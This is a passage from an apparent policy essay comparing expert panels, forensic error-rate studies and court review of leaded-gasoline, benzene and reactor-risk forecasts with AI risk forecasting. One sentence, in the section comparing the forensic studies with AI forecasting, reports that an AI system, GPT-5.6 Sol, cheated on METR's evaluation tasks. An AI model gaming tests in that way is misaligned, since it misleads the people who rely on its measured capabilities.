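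Zuckerman's description is too weak for the more common diseases, since several large studies had looked for a link and found none. It is more convincing for rare ones. Breast Implant Info's *When The Subject is Breast Implants, How Much Information is Enough?* argues that studies of a few thousand women cannot establish long-term safety for diseases as rare as scleroderma, which hardens the skin. Suppose a disease affects one woman in 100,000 each year and a study follows 5,000 women with implants for ten years. The researchers should expect half a case on average if implants are harmless and one case if implants double the risk. They would find no cases 61% of the time in the first situation and 37% in the second, so finding none would be little evidence that implants are safe. Pooling studies helps, and the panel did some of it, but a lay reader should still ask how many cases a study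 would have found if the danger were real.

Regulators have since linked some implants, mainly those with textured surfaces, to a rare lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. This does not show that the panel was wrong, because Pointer had asked it about connective tissue disease and immune dysfunction, not cancer. The selectors had considered adding a cancer specialist and decided against it. But anyone who remembered only that neutral scientists had cleared implants would have thought the panel's findings covered more than they did.

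### What a panel on AI forecasts would need

Pointer's selection rules would exclude most specialists in AI forecasting because of their employers, their funders or their published predictions. Medicine already had a similar problem with industry funding. When a lawyer asked one panelist whether any colleagues had industry grants, the panelist joked that many of the 200 people on the faculty would be fired without them.

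A regulator could instead let specialists with a stake in the outcome testify but not sit on the panel. For the invented blackout forecast, the panel could include a statistician to judge the consultants' growth curve and an engineer who protects power grids to judge their 40% chance that an attack succeeds. Neither would need to have worked on AI. They could question AI developers and their critics in public, after each witness had disclosed their employers, funders and earlier predictions. Panelists and their assistants would make the same disclosures and report any changes to an office that stayed open as long as the panel did.

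Baker (2025), in *Statistical Learning Can Help the Judiciary Fulfill Its Gatekeeping Role*, proposes a different remedy for partisan experts: relying more on data-driven algorithms and less on traditional statistical models. This could limit an expert's freedom to choose a convenient model where data are plentiful, but it offers little help with forecasts of an unprecedented AI catastrophe.

Speed matters more for AI than it did for implants. The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months, so a panel that took three years would be reviewing forecasts the project had already abandoned. Oregon's four-month process is a better model, although its advisers complained of unclear instructions and too little time, and the chemist had only a few weeks to write his report. A regulator could save time by keeping a list of experts already screened for conflicts of interest, as one of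 Pointer's panelists suggested, and by appointing a chair and setting a deadline at the start. Unlike a judge, it could also commission a review before anyone was harmed.

The panel's questions should be narrow. For the blackout forecast, the panel could examine only the chance that an attack succeeds. It should also give the date of its latest evidence and say what new results would require another review.

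A regulator would have to change Pointer's main question, however. The plaintiffs had the burden of proof, so his panel's finding that there was no reliable basis for concluding that implants cause disease was enough to defeat their claims. A regulator that got the same answer about a forecast would still have a decision to make, so it should ask the panel what range of probabilities the evidence can support and which missing measurement would narrow that range most. For implants in 1992, the answer to the second question was a large study of women who had them, and the first such study appeared two years later.

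## Bite marks, hair and firearms: methods admitted without proof that they work

Judge Pointer's selectors looked for scientists with no stake in breast implants, but when prosecutors offered evidence about bite marks, hairs or bullets, judges mostly relied on people who made their living from the method in question. Examiners in these fields decide whether a trace from a crime scene matches a sample from a known source. Their accuracy is fairly easy to test, because a researcher can fire a bullet from a known gun and ask an examiner whether it came from that gun. Yet firearms examiners had testified for about a century before anyone ran a well-designed test of how often they are wrong.

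### From similar marks to a single source

Manufacturing leaves tiny irregularities inside a gun, which scratch the bullets and cartridge cases fired from it. An examiner fires the suspect's gun and compares the test bullet with the crime-scene bullet under a microscope. Some features, such as the number of grooves in the barrel, are common to every gun of that model. Guns from one production run may also leave similar scratches, because the same worn tool cut their barrels. To identify a single gun, the examiner needs marks that no other gun would leave, but there is no published standard for telling these from marks shared by a production run.

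Firearms examiners also have no rule for how much similarity is enough. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) allows its members to declare a match when the marks show "sufficient agreement", meaning so much that a different source is a "practical impossibility". The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers, reviewed the field for President Obama. Its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), calls AFTE's definition circular, because agreement is sufficient whenever the examiner feels convinced. A jury needs to know how often bullets from different guns look this much alike, and an examiner can't learn this by studying the two bullets more closely.

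Bite-mark examiners assume that people's front teeth differ substantially and that skin records those differences accurately. According to PCAST, these examiners cannot even consistently agree on whether an injury is a human bite.

### Why courts kept admitting the evidence

In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider error rates, but *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024), a study of court rulings, found that most judges did not become more sceptical of firearms testimony as a result. Rulings on the subject surged more than a decade later, particularly after scientists published critical reports.

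Judges often relied on earlier rulings. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) notes that trial courts routinely admitted bite-mark evidence, commonly because other courts had done so. In Colorado, the defendant Ramon Rodriguez-Ortiz argued that he was entitled to a hearing on whether firearms comparison was reliable. The Colorado Bar Association's summary of his appeal, *People v. Rodriguez-Ortiz*, cites the numerous courts that had already ruled on the method's principles. In a decision published by New Jersey Courts, a trial judge considered detailed criticism of the method but held that precedent required treating it as reliable. Canadian courts have admitted firearms comparison for nearly 100 years, based largely on examiners' own claims, according to law professor Sara Gordon's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gordon on Gatekeeping Forensic Firearms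 Evidence in Canada* (2026). A court that merely follows an earlier one adds no evidence, just as Goldman's second expert adds none by repeating the first, so a long line of rulings can look like broad agreement without adding support for the method.

Examiners also pointed to their experience, but in real cases nobody knows for certain which gun fired the bullet, so examiners rarely learn of their mistakes. In *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, Chief Justice Fader (2023) describes the testimony of two examiners in a murder case. James Hamby, who had nearly 50 years in the field, said that a second examiner reviews every match and that he had never known one to disagree with the first. He seemed to regard this as a sign of reliability, although the second examiner knows the first one's answer before starting. Scott McVeigh, who had compared the bullets in the case, said that to his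 knowledge nobody in his laboratory had ever failed a proficiency test.

Some judges were also looking for the wrong kind of support. Jurs (2015), in *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, asked 158 state judges which *Daubert* factors helped them decide whether an expert was reliable. They chose general acceptance most often (96%) and error rate least often (70%). A judge who looked for acceptance and publication within the field would have found plenty of both for firearms analysis. Firearms examiners accept their method almost unanimously, and AFTE's journal publishes many of the supporting studies, which its reviewers check for "grammatical and technical correctness".

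### What the reviews found

DNA testing gave researchers an independent check on the older methods. By 2016 it had exonerated 342 people, many of whom had been convicted partly because of faulty forensic testimony. In 2002 FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 80 cases in which the bureau's examiners had judged hairs to be indistinguishable under a microscope. In nine of them (11%), the hairs came from different people.

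In 2009 the US National Research Council published a review of forensic science that Congress had requested. The review concluded that prosecutors were introducing much forensic evidence, including bite marks and firearms comparisons, "without any meaningful scientific validation". It also found that examiners could not say how many points of similarity justified a given level of confidence.

The FBI and the Justice Department then reviewed old testimony about hair. Their first results, released in 2015, showed that FBI examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in more than 95% of the cases where their testimony helped incriminate a defendant at trial. That figure measures how often examiners claimed more than the science supported. It is not an error rate like the 11%, which measures how often hairs they had matched came from different people, because an examiner can exaggerate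 the strength of a correct match.

In its 2016 report, PCAST looked for evidence that each method was accurate, that examiners would reach the same answer twice, and that different examiners would agree. It accepted test results as evidence, but not experience or professional certification. For fingerprints and firearms, it estimated the false-positive rate, which is the share wrongly called matches among comparisons where the samples came from different sources and the examiner gave a definite answer.

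| Study | Best estimate | Could be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, another crime laboratory | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as valid, provided that juries hear about these error rates. It found that firearms comparison fell short because only one suitable study existed. For bite marks, studies typically found false-positive rates above 10%, and PCAST advised against spending much money on trying to make the method valid. Jurors probably expect far lower error rates from all of these fields. In a survey cited by Koehler, people's median estimates of the error rates of five forensic methods ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million.

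### How a black-box study works

In a black-box study, researchers give examiners samples whose true source only the researchers know, and count the wrong answers. The researchers don't need to understand how the examiners decide, so the design is useful for methods that depend on personal judgment.

The Ames Laboratory, a US Energy Department laboratory with no ties to law enforcement, used 25 new pistols of the same model. Each of 218 examiners received 15 sets of cartridge cases. Each set contained one case of unknown origin and three from a known gun, and the examiner had to decide whether the known gun had fired the unknown case. The examiners did not know that it had done so in five of the 15 sets.

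Most earlier studies had a closed-set design, in which the correct gun was always among the options. An examiner could get a perfect score by choosing the closest match each time, whereas in a real case the right gun may be missing. The head of the Defense Department's forensic center, which helped fund the Ames study, compared such designs to a Sudoku puzzle, where each answer helps with the next. In four closed-set studies, examiners made two false matches in more than 10,000 answers. In a study in Miami-Dade, Florida, the correct gun was missing for two of every 15 samples. Examiners made four false matches in 192 definite answers about those samples, about 100 times the rate in the closed-set studies.

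Error rates in the Ames study also varied widely between examiners. Five people made 20 of the 22 false matches. Each examiner judged ten sets in which the known gun was not the source, so these five were wrong on about 40% of those sets, while the other 213 were wrong on about 0.1%. Few examiners therefore had an error rate near the average of 1 in 66, and a juror would need to know how the particular witness performs.

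### What to do with "inconclusive"

Examiners in the Ames study could also answer "inconclusive". When the known gun was not the source, they gave 1,421 correct eliminations, 22 false matches and 735 inconclusive answers. A second Ames study, completed in 2020, tested 173 examiners on bullets as well as cartridge cases. For bullets from different guns, 33.8% of the answers were correct eliminations, 0.7% were false matches and 65.3% were inconclusive. The apparent error rate depends heavily on how one counts the inconclusive answers:

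| Inconclusive answers count as | First study, cartridge cases | Second study, bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 / 2,178 = 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Neither (left out) | 22 / 1,443 = 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Wrong | 757 / 2,178 = 35% | 66% |

If inconclusive answers count as correct, an examiner can get a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" every time. If they are left out, examiners can improve their scores by avoiding the hardest comparisons. But counting them all as wrong penalizes an honest "I can't tell" as much as a wrongly declared match. David Faigman, a law school dean who testified for the defense in the Maryland case, counted them this way and compared the second study's results to flipping a coin. That understates the value of the examiners' definite answers. They declared a match for about 77% of the bullets that came from the same gun and 0.7% of those that did not, so a declared match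 was about 110 times as likely when the gun was the right one.

The main difficulty is that examiners may behave differently at work. They knew they were taking part in a study and that an inconclusive answer would not count against them. Suppose that in real cases, where the police are waiting for an answer, they declared a match in one in ten of the comparisons they would have called inconclusive in the study. The false-positive rate for bullets would rise from 0.7% to about 7%, and examiners would be only about 11 times as likely to declare a match with the right gun as with a wrong one. Fader's opinion includes a related calculation. The examiners could choose between three grades of inconclusive, and if only the grade closest to a match counted as a false match, the false-positive rate would be 10.13%.

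An inconclusive answer is modest evidence that the suspect's gun was not the source, because examiners gave one for 65.3% of the bullets from different guns and 20.5% of those from the same gun. A jury is unlikely to realize this unless somebody explains it.

The second Ames study also tested consistency. When examiners unknowingly received the same bullets again, they repeated their answer for 79% of the matching sets and 65% of the nonmatching sets. When a different examiner judged the bullets, the two examiners agreed on 68% of the matching sets and 31% of the nonmatching sets. Some of these disagreements were only between grades of inconclusive, but a more forgiving way of grouping the answers raised the 31% only to 49%. Before the study appeared, McVeigh had testified that the method's repeatability was "not in question".

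### The forensic community's replies

The day after PCAST released its report, the American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories (2016) called it political and its authors inexperienced. Koehler summarizes this and other responses. The FBI said that PCAST had invented its own criteria and ignored many published studies. The American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors called PCAST's definition of a rigorous study arbitrary and wanted practitioners to help design the research. The National District Attorneys Association (2016) challenged the report's logic in a letter to President Obama. The association's president argued that these methods are partly technical skills and should not have to meet the standard for scientific validity. The Supreme Court had already limited that argument in *Kumho Tire*, which requires judges to check the reliability of technical experts too.

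The Department of Justice later rejected PCAST's claim that only black-box studies of a particular design can establish error rates. The department has a point in principle, since researchers can learn about a method in several ways. But the closed-set studies suggested an error rate about a hundredth of what more realistic designs found, so a court can't treat all the designs as equally informative. Agar (2022), in a defense of unrestricted firearms testimony, also fairly complains that nobody had peer-reviewed PCAST's report. The same was true of the Ames study that PCAST relied on.

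PCAST's standard could be met. The FBI had run a suitable study of fingerprints, which PCAST praised. In separate research, FBI scientists found that when examiners declared a match, they had usually seen the known print and then changed which features they had marked on the crime-scene print. The FBI now requires examiners to record their analysis of the crime-scene print before seeing the known print.

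### How courts have ruled since

After the 2009 review, some judges stopped examiners from claiming certainty but still let them declare a match. After PCAST's report, a minority went further, most famously in *Abruquah*. Kobina Abruquah's roommate was shot dead in Maryland in 2012, and McVeigh, the firearms examiner, told the jury that the bullets had at some point been fired from Abruquah's Taurus revolver. Under cross-examination at an earlier hearing, McVeigh had admitted that he did not know how Taurus made that revolver, or how many from the same production run had reached the area. A lawyer can ask about both without training in metallurgy, and the answers mattered because guns from the same run may leave similar marks.

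In June 2023 Maryland's Supreme Court ruled four to three that McVeigh could tell the jury the marks were consistent with the revolver, but could not state without qualification that the revolver had fired the bullets. The court ordered a new trial. In judging whether the method was generally accepted, Fader, writing for the majority, considered the views of the wider scientific community as well as those of the examiners, whose livelihoods depend on the method. The dissenters thought the court should have deferred to the trial judge, who had heard the witnesses and admitted the testimony.

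For-Sci-Law's *Maryland Supreme Court Resists "Unqualified" Firearms-toolmark Testimony* (2023) calls this the first such ruling by a state supreme court, but points out that the court didn't say what qualification an examiner must give. AFTE reasonably made the same complaint in its response. A Maryland appeals court has since allowed an examiner to testify that a single unknown gun "could not be excluded" as the source of evidence from two crime scenes, according to Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025). That wording is accurate, but jurors who don't know how many other guns also fit may hear it as a match. Mealey's *Maryland Appeals Court Finds Abruquah II Toolmark Ruling Doesn't Mandate New Trial* (2026) reports that a man convicted of murder on the older kind of testimony, before the ruling, did not get a new trial, partly because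 his lawyer should have known that the evidence was in dispute.

Oregon's Court of Appeals went further in May 2025. In *State v. Adams* (Egan, 2025), it reversed the convictions of Odell Tony Adams, whom the state had linked to a shooting through cartridge cases. The court held that the state had not shown AFTE's method to be scientifically valid, partly because each examiner has a different error rate. In the Ames study, for example, five examiners made nearly all the false matches. Oregon's Supreme Court has agreed to review the decision, according to a later opinion of the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025).

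The Gazette (2026) reported that Colorado appeals judges acknowledged the scientific criticism but upheld the convictions. In February 2026 the Colorado Supreme Court (2026) agreed to decide in Rodriguez-Ortiz's case whether firearms comparison is admissible at all. American courts still disagree about this seventeen years after the National Research Council's report.

### How far the comparison with AI forecasting goes

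When a small field builds, runs and reviews its own tests, its members can agree with one another and still be wrong. AI forecasting has some of this problem, since many forecasters rely on METR's measurements and on one another's models. Tests of AI systems can also resemble closed-set studies, because each task has an answer that a computer can check, while a researcher at work may not know whether a problem has a solution. METR had to decide how to count the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, a choice much like the one the Ames researchers faced.

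But AI forecasters have been much more open than firearms examiners were. The AI Futures Project published its code, which helped outsiders find faults in its model. Many forecasters give ranges and disagree in public, whereas some examiners claimed to be 100% certain. The dates of some AI forecasts have also passed, so anyone can compare them with what happened. Openness is limited when the evidence belongs to a company, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

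Firearms examiners could have measured their error rate at any time by test-firing more bullets, but nobody can measure the error rate of forecasts of an unprecedented AI catastrophe. It would be unfair to reject such a forecast just because it has no measured error rate, but an official can still object if the forecasters haven't checked the parts that can be checked.

Consistency is one of those parts. A ministry could give the evidence behind the invented blackout forecast to three teams that haven't seen the consultants' answer, and ask each for a probability. If they answered 3%, 12% and 40%, the ministry would know the consultants' 30% depended heavily on who had done the work. If all three said about 30%, they could still be making the same mistake, especially if they had learned the same methods from the same people.

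## Leaded gasoline and benzene: how judges reviewed regulators' risk estimates

When a company sues to overturn a safety rule, judges review a forecast that a government agency has already acted on. Two American lawsuits of this kind concerned lead in gasoline, decided in 1976, and benzene in factories, decided in 1980. Neither agency could point to people who had clearly been harmed at the levels it wanted to prohibit. Judges upheld the lead rule and struck down the benzene rule.

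### The evidence on lead

Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in 1923 to make engines run more efficiently, and by the mid-1970s about 90% of American gasoline contained it. In November 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead gradually over five years. Refiners and makers of lead additives sued. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set out the evidence in its 1976 decision, *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent*.

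Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large amounts and that cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. They disagreed about how much of that airborne lead reached people's blood, since people also took in lead from food and some children ate old paint. Doctors saw clear symptoms of poisoning at 80 to 100 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. EPA chose 40 micrograms as a warning level, while admitting that no sharp line separates health from disease.

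EPA then estimated how much lead in the air would bring someone to that level. In an earlier experiment, a man whose diet contained 600 micrograms of lead a day had reached 40. The body absorbs about 10% of the lead in food, so he was absorbing 60 micrograms a day. An average adult absorbs only 20 to 30 from food, and the air would have to supply the rest. EPA assumed that a person breathes 20 cubic meters of air a day and absorbs 30% of the lead in it. Parts of several large cities had 5 micrograms per cubic meter, which gives:

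20 × 5 × 0.30 = 30 micrograms a day

Someone who absorbed another 30 from food would reach the warning level within a year.

Two experiments supported this calculation. In one, volunteer prisoners lived for 18 weeks in a chamber with about twice as much lead in the air as the worst cities had. Their average blood lead level rose from about 20 to 37, while that of a control group on the same diet barely changed. In the other, researchers added a tracer to a man's food to tell the lead he ate from the lead he breathed. At 2 micrograms per cubic meter, he absorbed about 15 micrograms a day from the air, a good match for the 12 that EPA's formula predicts. However, the researchers had results for only two people.

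Surveys of the wider population were less consistent. People in cities with more lead in the air did not reliably have more lead in their blood, but within a single city, people exposed to more airborne lead did. EPA relied on the comparisons within cities because people in the same city had more similar diets. This was reasonable, though a forecaster who wanted a particular answer could have made the same choice. EPA also suspected that small children swallowed street dust containing lead from car exhaust, but it had only indirect evidence.

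Judge Malcolm Wilkey's dissent quotes objections from the White House science office and several departments. The health secretary, Elliot Richardson, wrote that there was no firm evidence that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. These objections concerned EPA's first two reports on the health risks. EPA published a third report with the final rule, after a court had given it 30 days to decide.

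### Acting before anyone could prove harm

The Clean Air Act let EPA regulate a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The companies argued that this required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. A three-judge panel struck down the rule two to one. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel wanted facts showing that cars added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount was a significant hazard to a substantial part of the population. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four.

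Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, pointed out that something can be a danger without causing harm, as when a hurricane threatens a town and then misses it. He also held that danger depends on both the severity and the likelihood of harm, so a small chance of a great harm may justify a rule when the same chance of a minor harm would not. The lead from cars also did not have to be dangerous by itself. If food and air each contributed 30 micrograms to a person's blood level, the two together would pass the warning level even though neither would reach it alone.

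Wright's best argument was that the proof the companies wanted might come only after the damage. The effects of low doses could take a lifetime to appear. Everyone was exposed, so researchers could not find an unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses to get results sooner. He therefore refused to demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". He allowed EPA to reason from trends, theory and incomplete data, but not from "hunches or wild guesses".

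The majority upheld EPA's decision without deciding that EPA was right. Wright wrote that the court might well have upheld a decision not to restrict lead on the same record of more than 10,000 pages. When a court upholds an agency's forecast, an official can conclude only that the forecast had a rational basis.

Later evidence supported EPA. Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980 as they used less leaded gasoline, according to a national health survey. In 1985 EPA lowered the limit on lead in gasoline much further, as Judge Silberman recounts in a later case. American health authorities now consider a child's blood lead high at 3.5 micrograms per deciliter, less than a tenth of EPA's old warning level, so the agency had probably understated the danger.

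### Bazelon and Leventhal on what judges should check

Two judges who voted for EPA disagreed about how a court should review such evidence. David Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to weigh scientific studies. He wanted them to check that the agency had disclosed its evidence, heard objections and explained its decision, so that scientists and the public could find the mistakes. The lawsuit itself was the best support for his view. The panel reviewed the studies and concluded that EPA had made clear errors, but the full court reviewed them again and found EPA's reasoning rational, by one vote. Bazelon feared that judges with opposing views would each produce a plausible but oversimplified reading of the data.

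Bazelon's approach also gives lay reviewers specific gaps to look for in an agency's records, which they can notice without knowing chemistry. He complained that EPA's files did not clearly show when it had received each study or when it had let the companies comment on it.

Harold Leventhal replied that Congress gave agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them. If judges look only at procedure, they may approve a decision that makes no sense, and the public will believe that somebody has examined it. Leventhal thought no review at all would be better than this "charade". He wanted judges to learn enough to recognize irrational reasoning, as they already had to in patent cases, and to uphold rational decisions even when they disagreed with them. He did not want them to choose between scientists.

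Suppose the energy ministry publishes the invented blackout forecast, and a critic objects that the hacking exercises had no defenders. The consultants reply that they ran every exercise three times. The procedure looks complete, because they have disclosed their method and responded to the objection. But an official has to understand the objection to see that the reply doesn't answer it. Leventhal is right about this, although the official needs only a modest understanding. Bazelon's procedure still brought the objection and the reply into the open.

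In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a case about nuclear power, the Supreme Court overturned one of Bazelon's decisions and held that judges generally cannot make agencies follow more procedures than the law requires. Judges could still review whether an agency's explanation was coherent. *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (Fisher, Pascual and Wagner, 2015) examined every court challenge to the science behind EPA's national air quality standards. At first, judges admitted they had no framework for evaluating the science. Over the next two decades, EPA began to explain in advance how it would weigh different kinds of evidence, and judges became more rigorous because they could hold the agency to its own method. Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose one of the best-run regulatory programs, and one of them worked at EPA, so other agencies may not have improved in the same way.

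### Benzene and the "significant risk"

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high exposures. The U.S. Supreme Court found very little evidence that it causes leukemia at or below 10 ppm. In the only study that suggested such a risk, three of 594 Dow Chemical workers had died of leukemia, compared with an expected 0.2 deaths.

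Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in only about one such group in 870, so it is a poor explanation unless researchers had looked at many groups. But the three men had probably worked with other chemicals that may cause cancer, and nobody in the study with much higher benzene exposure had died of leukemia. Dow's researchers did not consider their result proof.

OSHA's policy was to presume that no amount of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless somebody proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve without ruin. It therefore asked the public whether a benzene limit of 1 ppm was feasible, but not whether exposure at the existing limit of 10 ppm was dangerous. OSHA estimated that the rule would require $266 million in equipment, about $200 million in other first-year costs and $34 million a year after that. It would reduce exposure for about 35,000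 workers.

The Supreme Court struck down the rule by five to four in 1980, but the five did not agree on a reason. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality, the largest group on the winning side. He argued that a workplace can be safe and still carry some risk, since driving carries risk and few people call it unsafe. Before tightening a limit, OSHA had to show that workers more likely than not faced a "significant" risk. It did not have to show that any given worker would more likely than not fall ill. Stevens feared that without this requirement, OSHA could impose enormous costs to remove tiny risks from thousands of substances.

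He wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. But if regularly breathing gasoline vapor that contains benzene has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well want to reduce the risk. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", because OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

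The examples are hard to compare because the first figure is for one drink and the second is for regular exposure. Someone who takes five drinks a day for 70 years takes about 128,000 drinks, which raises the first risk to about one in 8,000. The two risks then differ by a factor of about eight instead of a million. An official who hears that a risk is one in a billion should ask whether that is per use, per person or per year.

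An industry witness had calculated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that would be 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half of Stevens's one in a thousand. OSHA could have accepted this estimate and argued that the risk was significant, or shown why the estimate was too low. Instead, it said the benefits could not be quantified precisely and relied on its general policy.

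Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, warned that demanding a number when science cannot supply one will either paralyze the agency or push it to present speculation as measurement. He also argued that facts can at most describe the size of a risk, and that whether people should have to bear it is a policy choice.

Later events partly support both justices. In 1987 OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again, this time estimating that out of 1,000 workers who breathed 10 ppm throughout their careers, about 95 would die of leukemia because of it, compared with about 10 at 1 ppm. The agency was able to estimate the risk, and it was far above one in a thousand. But the agency needed nine years to do so, and it had to extrapolate from workers with higher exposures, which is the kind of assumption Marshall had in mind.

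### Deference when nobody knows

The Supreme Court was much less demanding in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule required power plant licensing boards to assume that buried long-lived waste would never leak once its repository was sealed, although no such repository existed. Bazelon, writing for the appeals court, had rejected the rule because it stopped the boards from considering how uncertain this assumption was.

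The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It noted that the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and had used pessimistic figures elsewhere in the same calculation, for example by assuming that radioactive gases would escape before sealing. It also held that when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, a court "must generally be at its most deferential". Elliott (2021) calls this "no look" review, while the law professors Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule prefer the term "powerfully deferential".

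Under this approach, judges check an agency least where its evidence is weakest. They also defer to the agency whether it finds danger or safety. They deferred to a warning about lead and to a reassuring assumption about nuclear waste, which nobody has been able to check because the United States still has no permanent repository for waste from commercial reactors. They could equally defer to an AI regulator that found no danger.

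In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judges' forty-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. The court in the leaded gasoline case gave "great deference" to EPA's view that "will endanger" meant a significant risk of harm, which a court today could not do. *Loper Bright* did not change the deferential review of an agency's factual findings and policy choices, and Congress can still give an agency discretion by saying so clearly.

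A court could therefore accept an American AI regulator's forecast and still rule against it over the meaning of a phrase such as "unreasonable risk". Legislators can reduce that danger by stating in the law how likely and how severe a harm must be before the regulator may act. Congress did something similar for air pollution in 1977, when it replaced "will endanger" with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" and left the judgment to the EPA administrator.

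### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. Wright faced the same problem with lead. It is in some ways worse for AI, because developers may replace a system before anyone finishes testing it, whereas lead stayed the same while scientists studied it.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an AI safety bill, argues much as Wright did that policymakers should consider credible predictions as well as harm that has already happened. It reasons that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. That comparison makes prediction look easier than it is, because AI forecasters have nothing like physicists' well-tested theory of nuclear explosions. The report's recommendations are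 more cautious than the comparison. Disclosure by developers, outside testing and incident reporting, which are among them, would produce better evidence whether or not the worst predictions are right.

Another response is to choose policies that depend less on the forecast. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes a guide that three researchers developed with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The researchers advise governments not to focus only on predicting probabilities. Governments can also reduce society's weak points, limit how far a harm spreads, and keep the ability to change course. Régis and colleagues observe that we may know AI helps with some hacking tasks without knowing how much it will increase attacks across an economy. Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build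 defenses'*, reports similar advice from Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI.

In the blackout example, the ministry's €20 million security rule was worth its cost only if the chance of the €200 million blackout was above 10%. Suppose the ministry instead spends €20 million on backup power and spare equipment that would prevent the same loss and also save €14 million in expected storm damage. Reducing the AI risk now has to justify only the remaining €6 million, so the threshold falls to 3%. The 7.5% estimate from the sensitivity analysis now supports the spending, and only the second consultancy's 2% does not.

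Even when it invests in resilience, the ministry still needs numbers to decide how much backup power to buy and whether the money would do more good in hospitals. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Such prices would be rough, but someone would have to write down the assumptions behind them. Resilience is also little use against a disaster that leaves no survivors, so for that risk governments still have to rely on prevention and uncertain forecasts.

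### Acting on a bad forecast or ignoring a good one

If EPA had overestimated the risk from lead, refiners would have wasted money and crude oil until the agency relaxed the rule, but ignoring a correct forecast would have left children with brain damage that no later rule could undo. That difference is a good reason to accept weaker evidence for acting than for waiting.

The balance was less clear for benzene. *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case* quotes Stevens telling one of the lawyers, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." In 1989 William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated that exposures above 1 ppm during the nine-year delay would eventually cause 30 to 490 leukemia deaths. By OSHA's figures, complying with the rule over those years would have cost about $730 million. That is $1.5 million to $24 million per death prevented, in the dollars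 of the time, or somewhat less if the equipment kept protecting workers afterward. The delay looks like a serious mistake at the lower figure but is much easier to defend at the higher one.

Acting on a bad forecast can also cause harm that is hard to see. If the ministry banned AI agents from the grid's networks, it would lose agents that might have found weaknesses before attackers did, and nobody could identify the blackout they would have prevented.

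Regulators can limit the harm from both mistakes by acting in stages. EPA reduced lead over five years, which gave refiners time to adapt and the agency time to consider new evidence. Stevens suggested that OSHA could set a moderate limit for benzene, require monitoring and medical tests below it, and tighten the limit if the results showed that it was too high. The ministry could likewise require power companies to report attempted attacks now, and impose the costly security rule only if agents broke into a defended replica of the grid's control system. This approach works only if the warning comes before the harm. Leukemia can take years to develop, so the first cases may appear long after the exposure that caused them.

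## Reactor accidents and swine flu: two official forecasts examined afterwards

In 1977 two American government agencies commissioned reviews of forecasts that officials had already relied on. One forecast was that a deadly accident at a nuclear power plant was extremely unlikely, and the other was that a deadly flu pandemic was a strong possibility. Unlike the judges in the lead and benzene cases, who had to decide whether a regulator had acted lawfully, these reviewers could ask how the forecasters had reached their conclusions and what officials had done with them. Seven specialists spent a year on the reactor study and found serious errors in its calculations. The flu forecast contained hardly any calculations, and a few plain questions could have exposed its main weaknesses.

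### Estimating an accident that has never happened

In 1975 about 50 large nuclear plants were operating in the United States. None had ever had an accident that released much radioactivity, so the government had to estimate the risk without past accidents to count. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a three-year effort, costing about $4 million, that produced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400 after its document number. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

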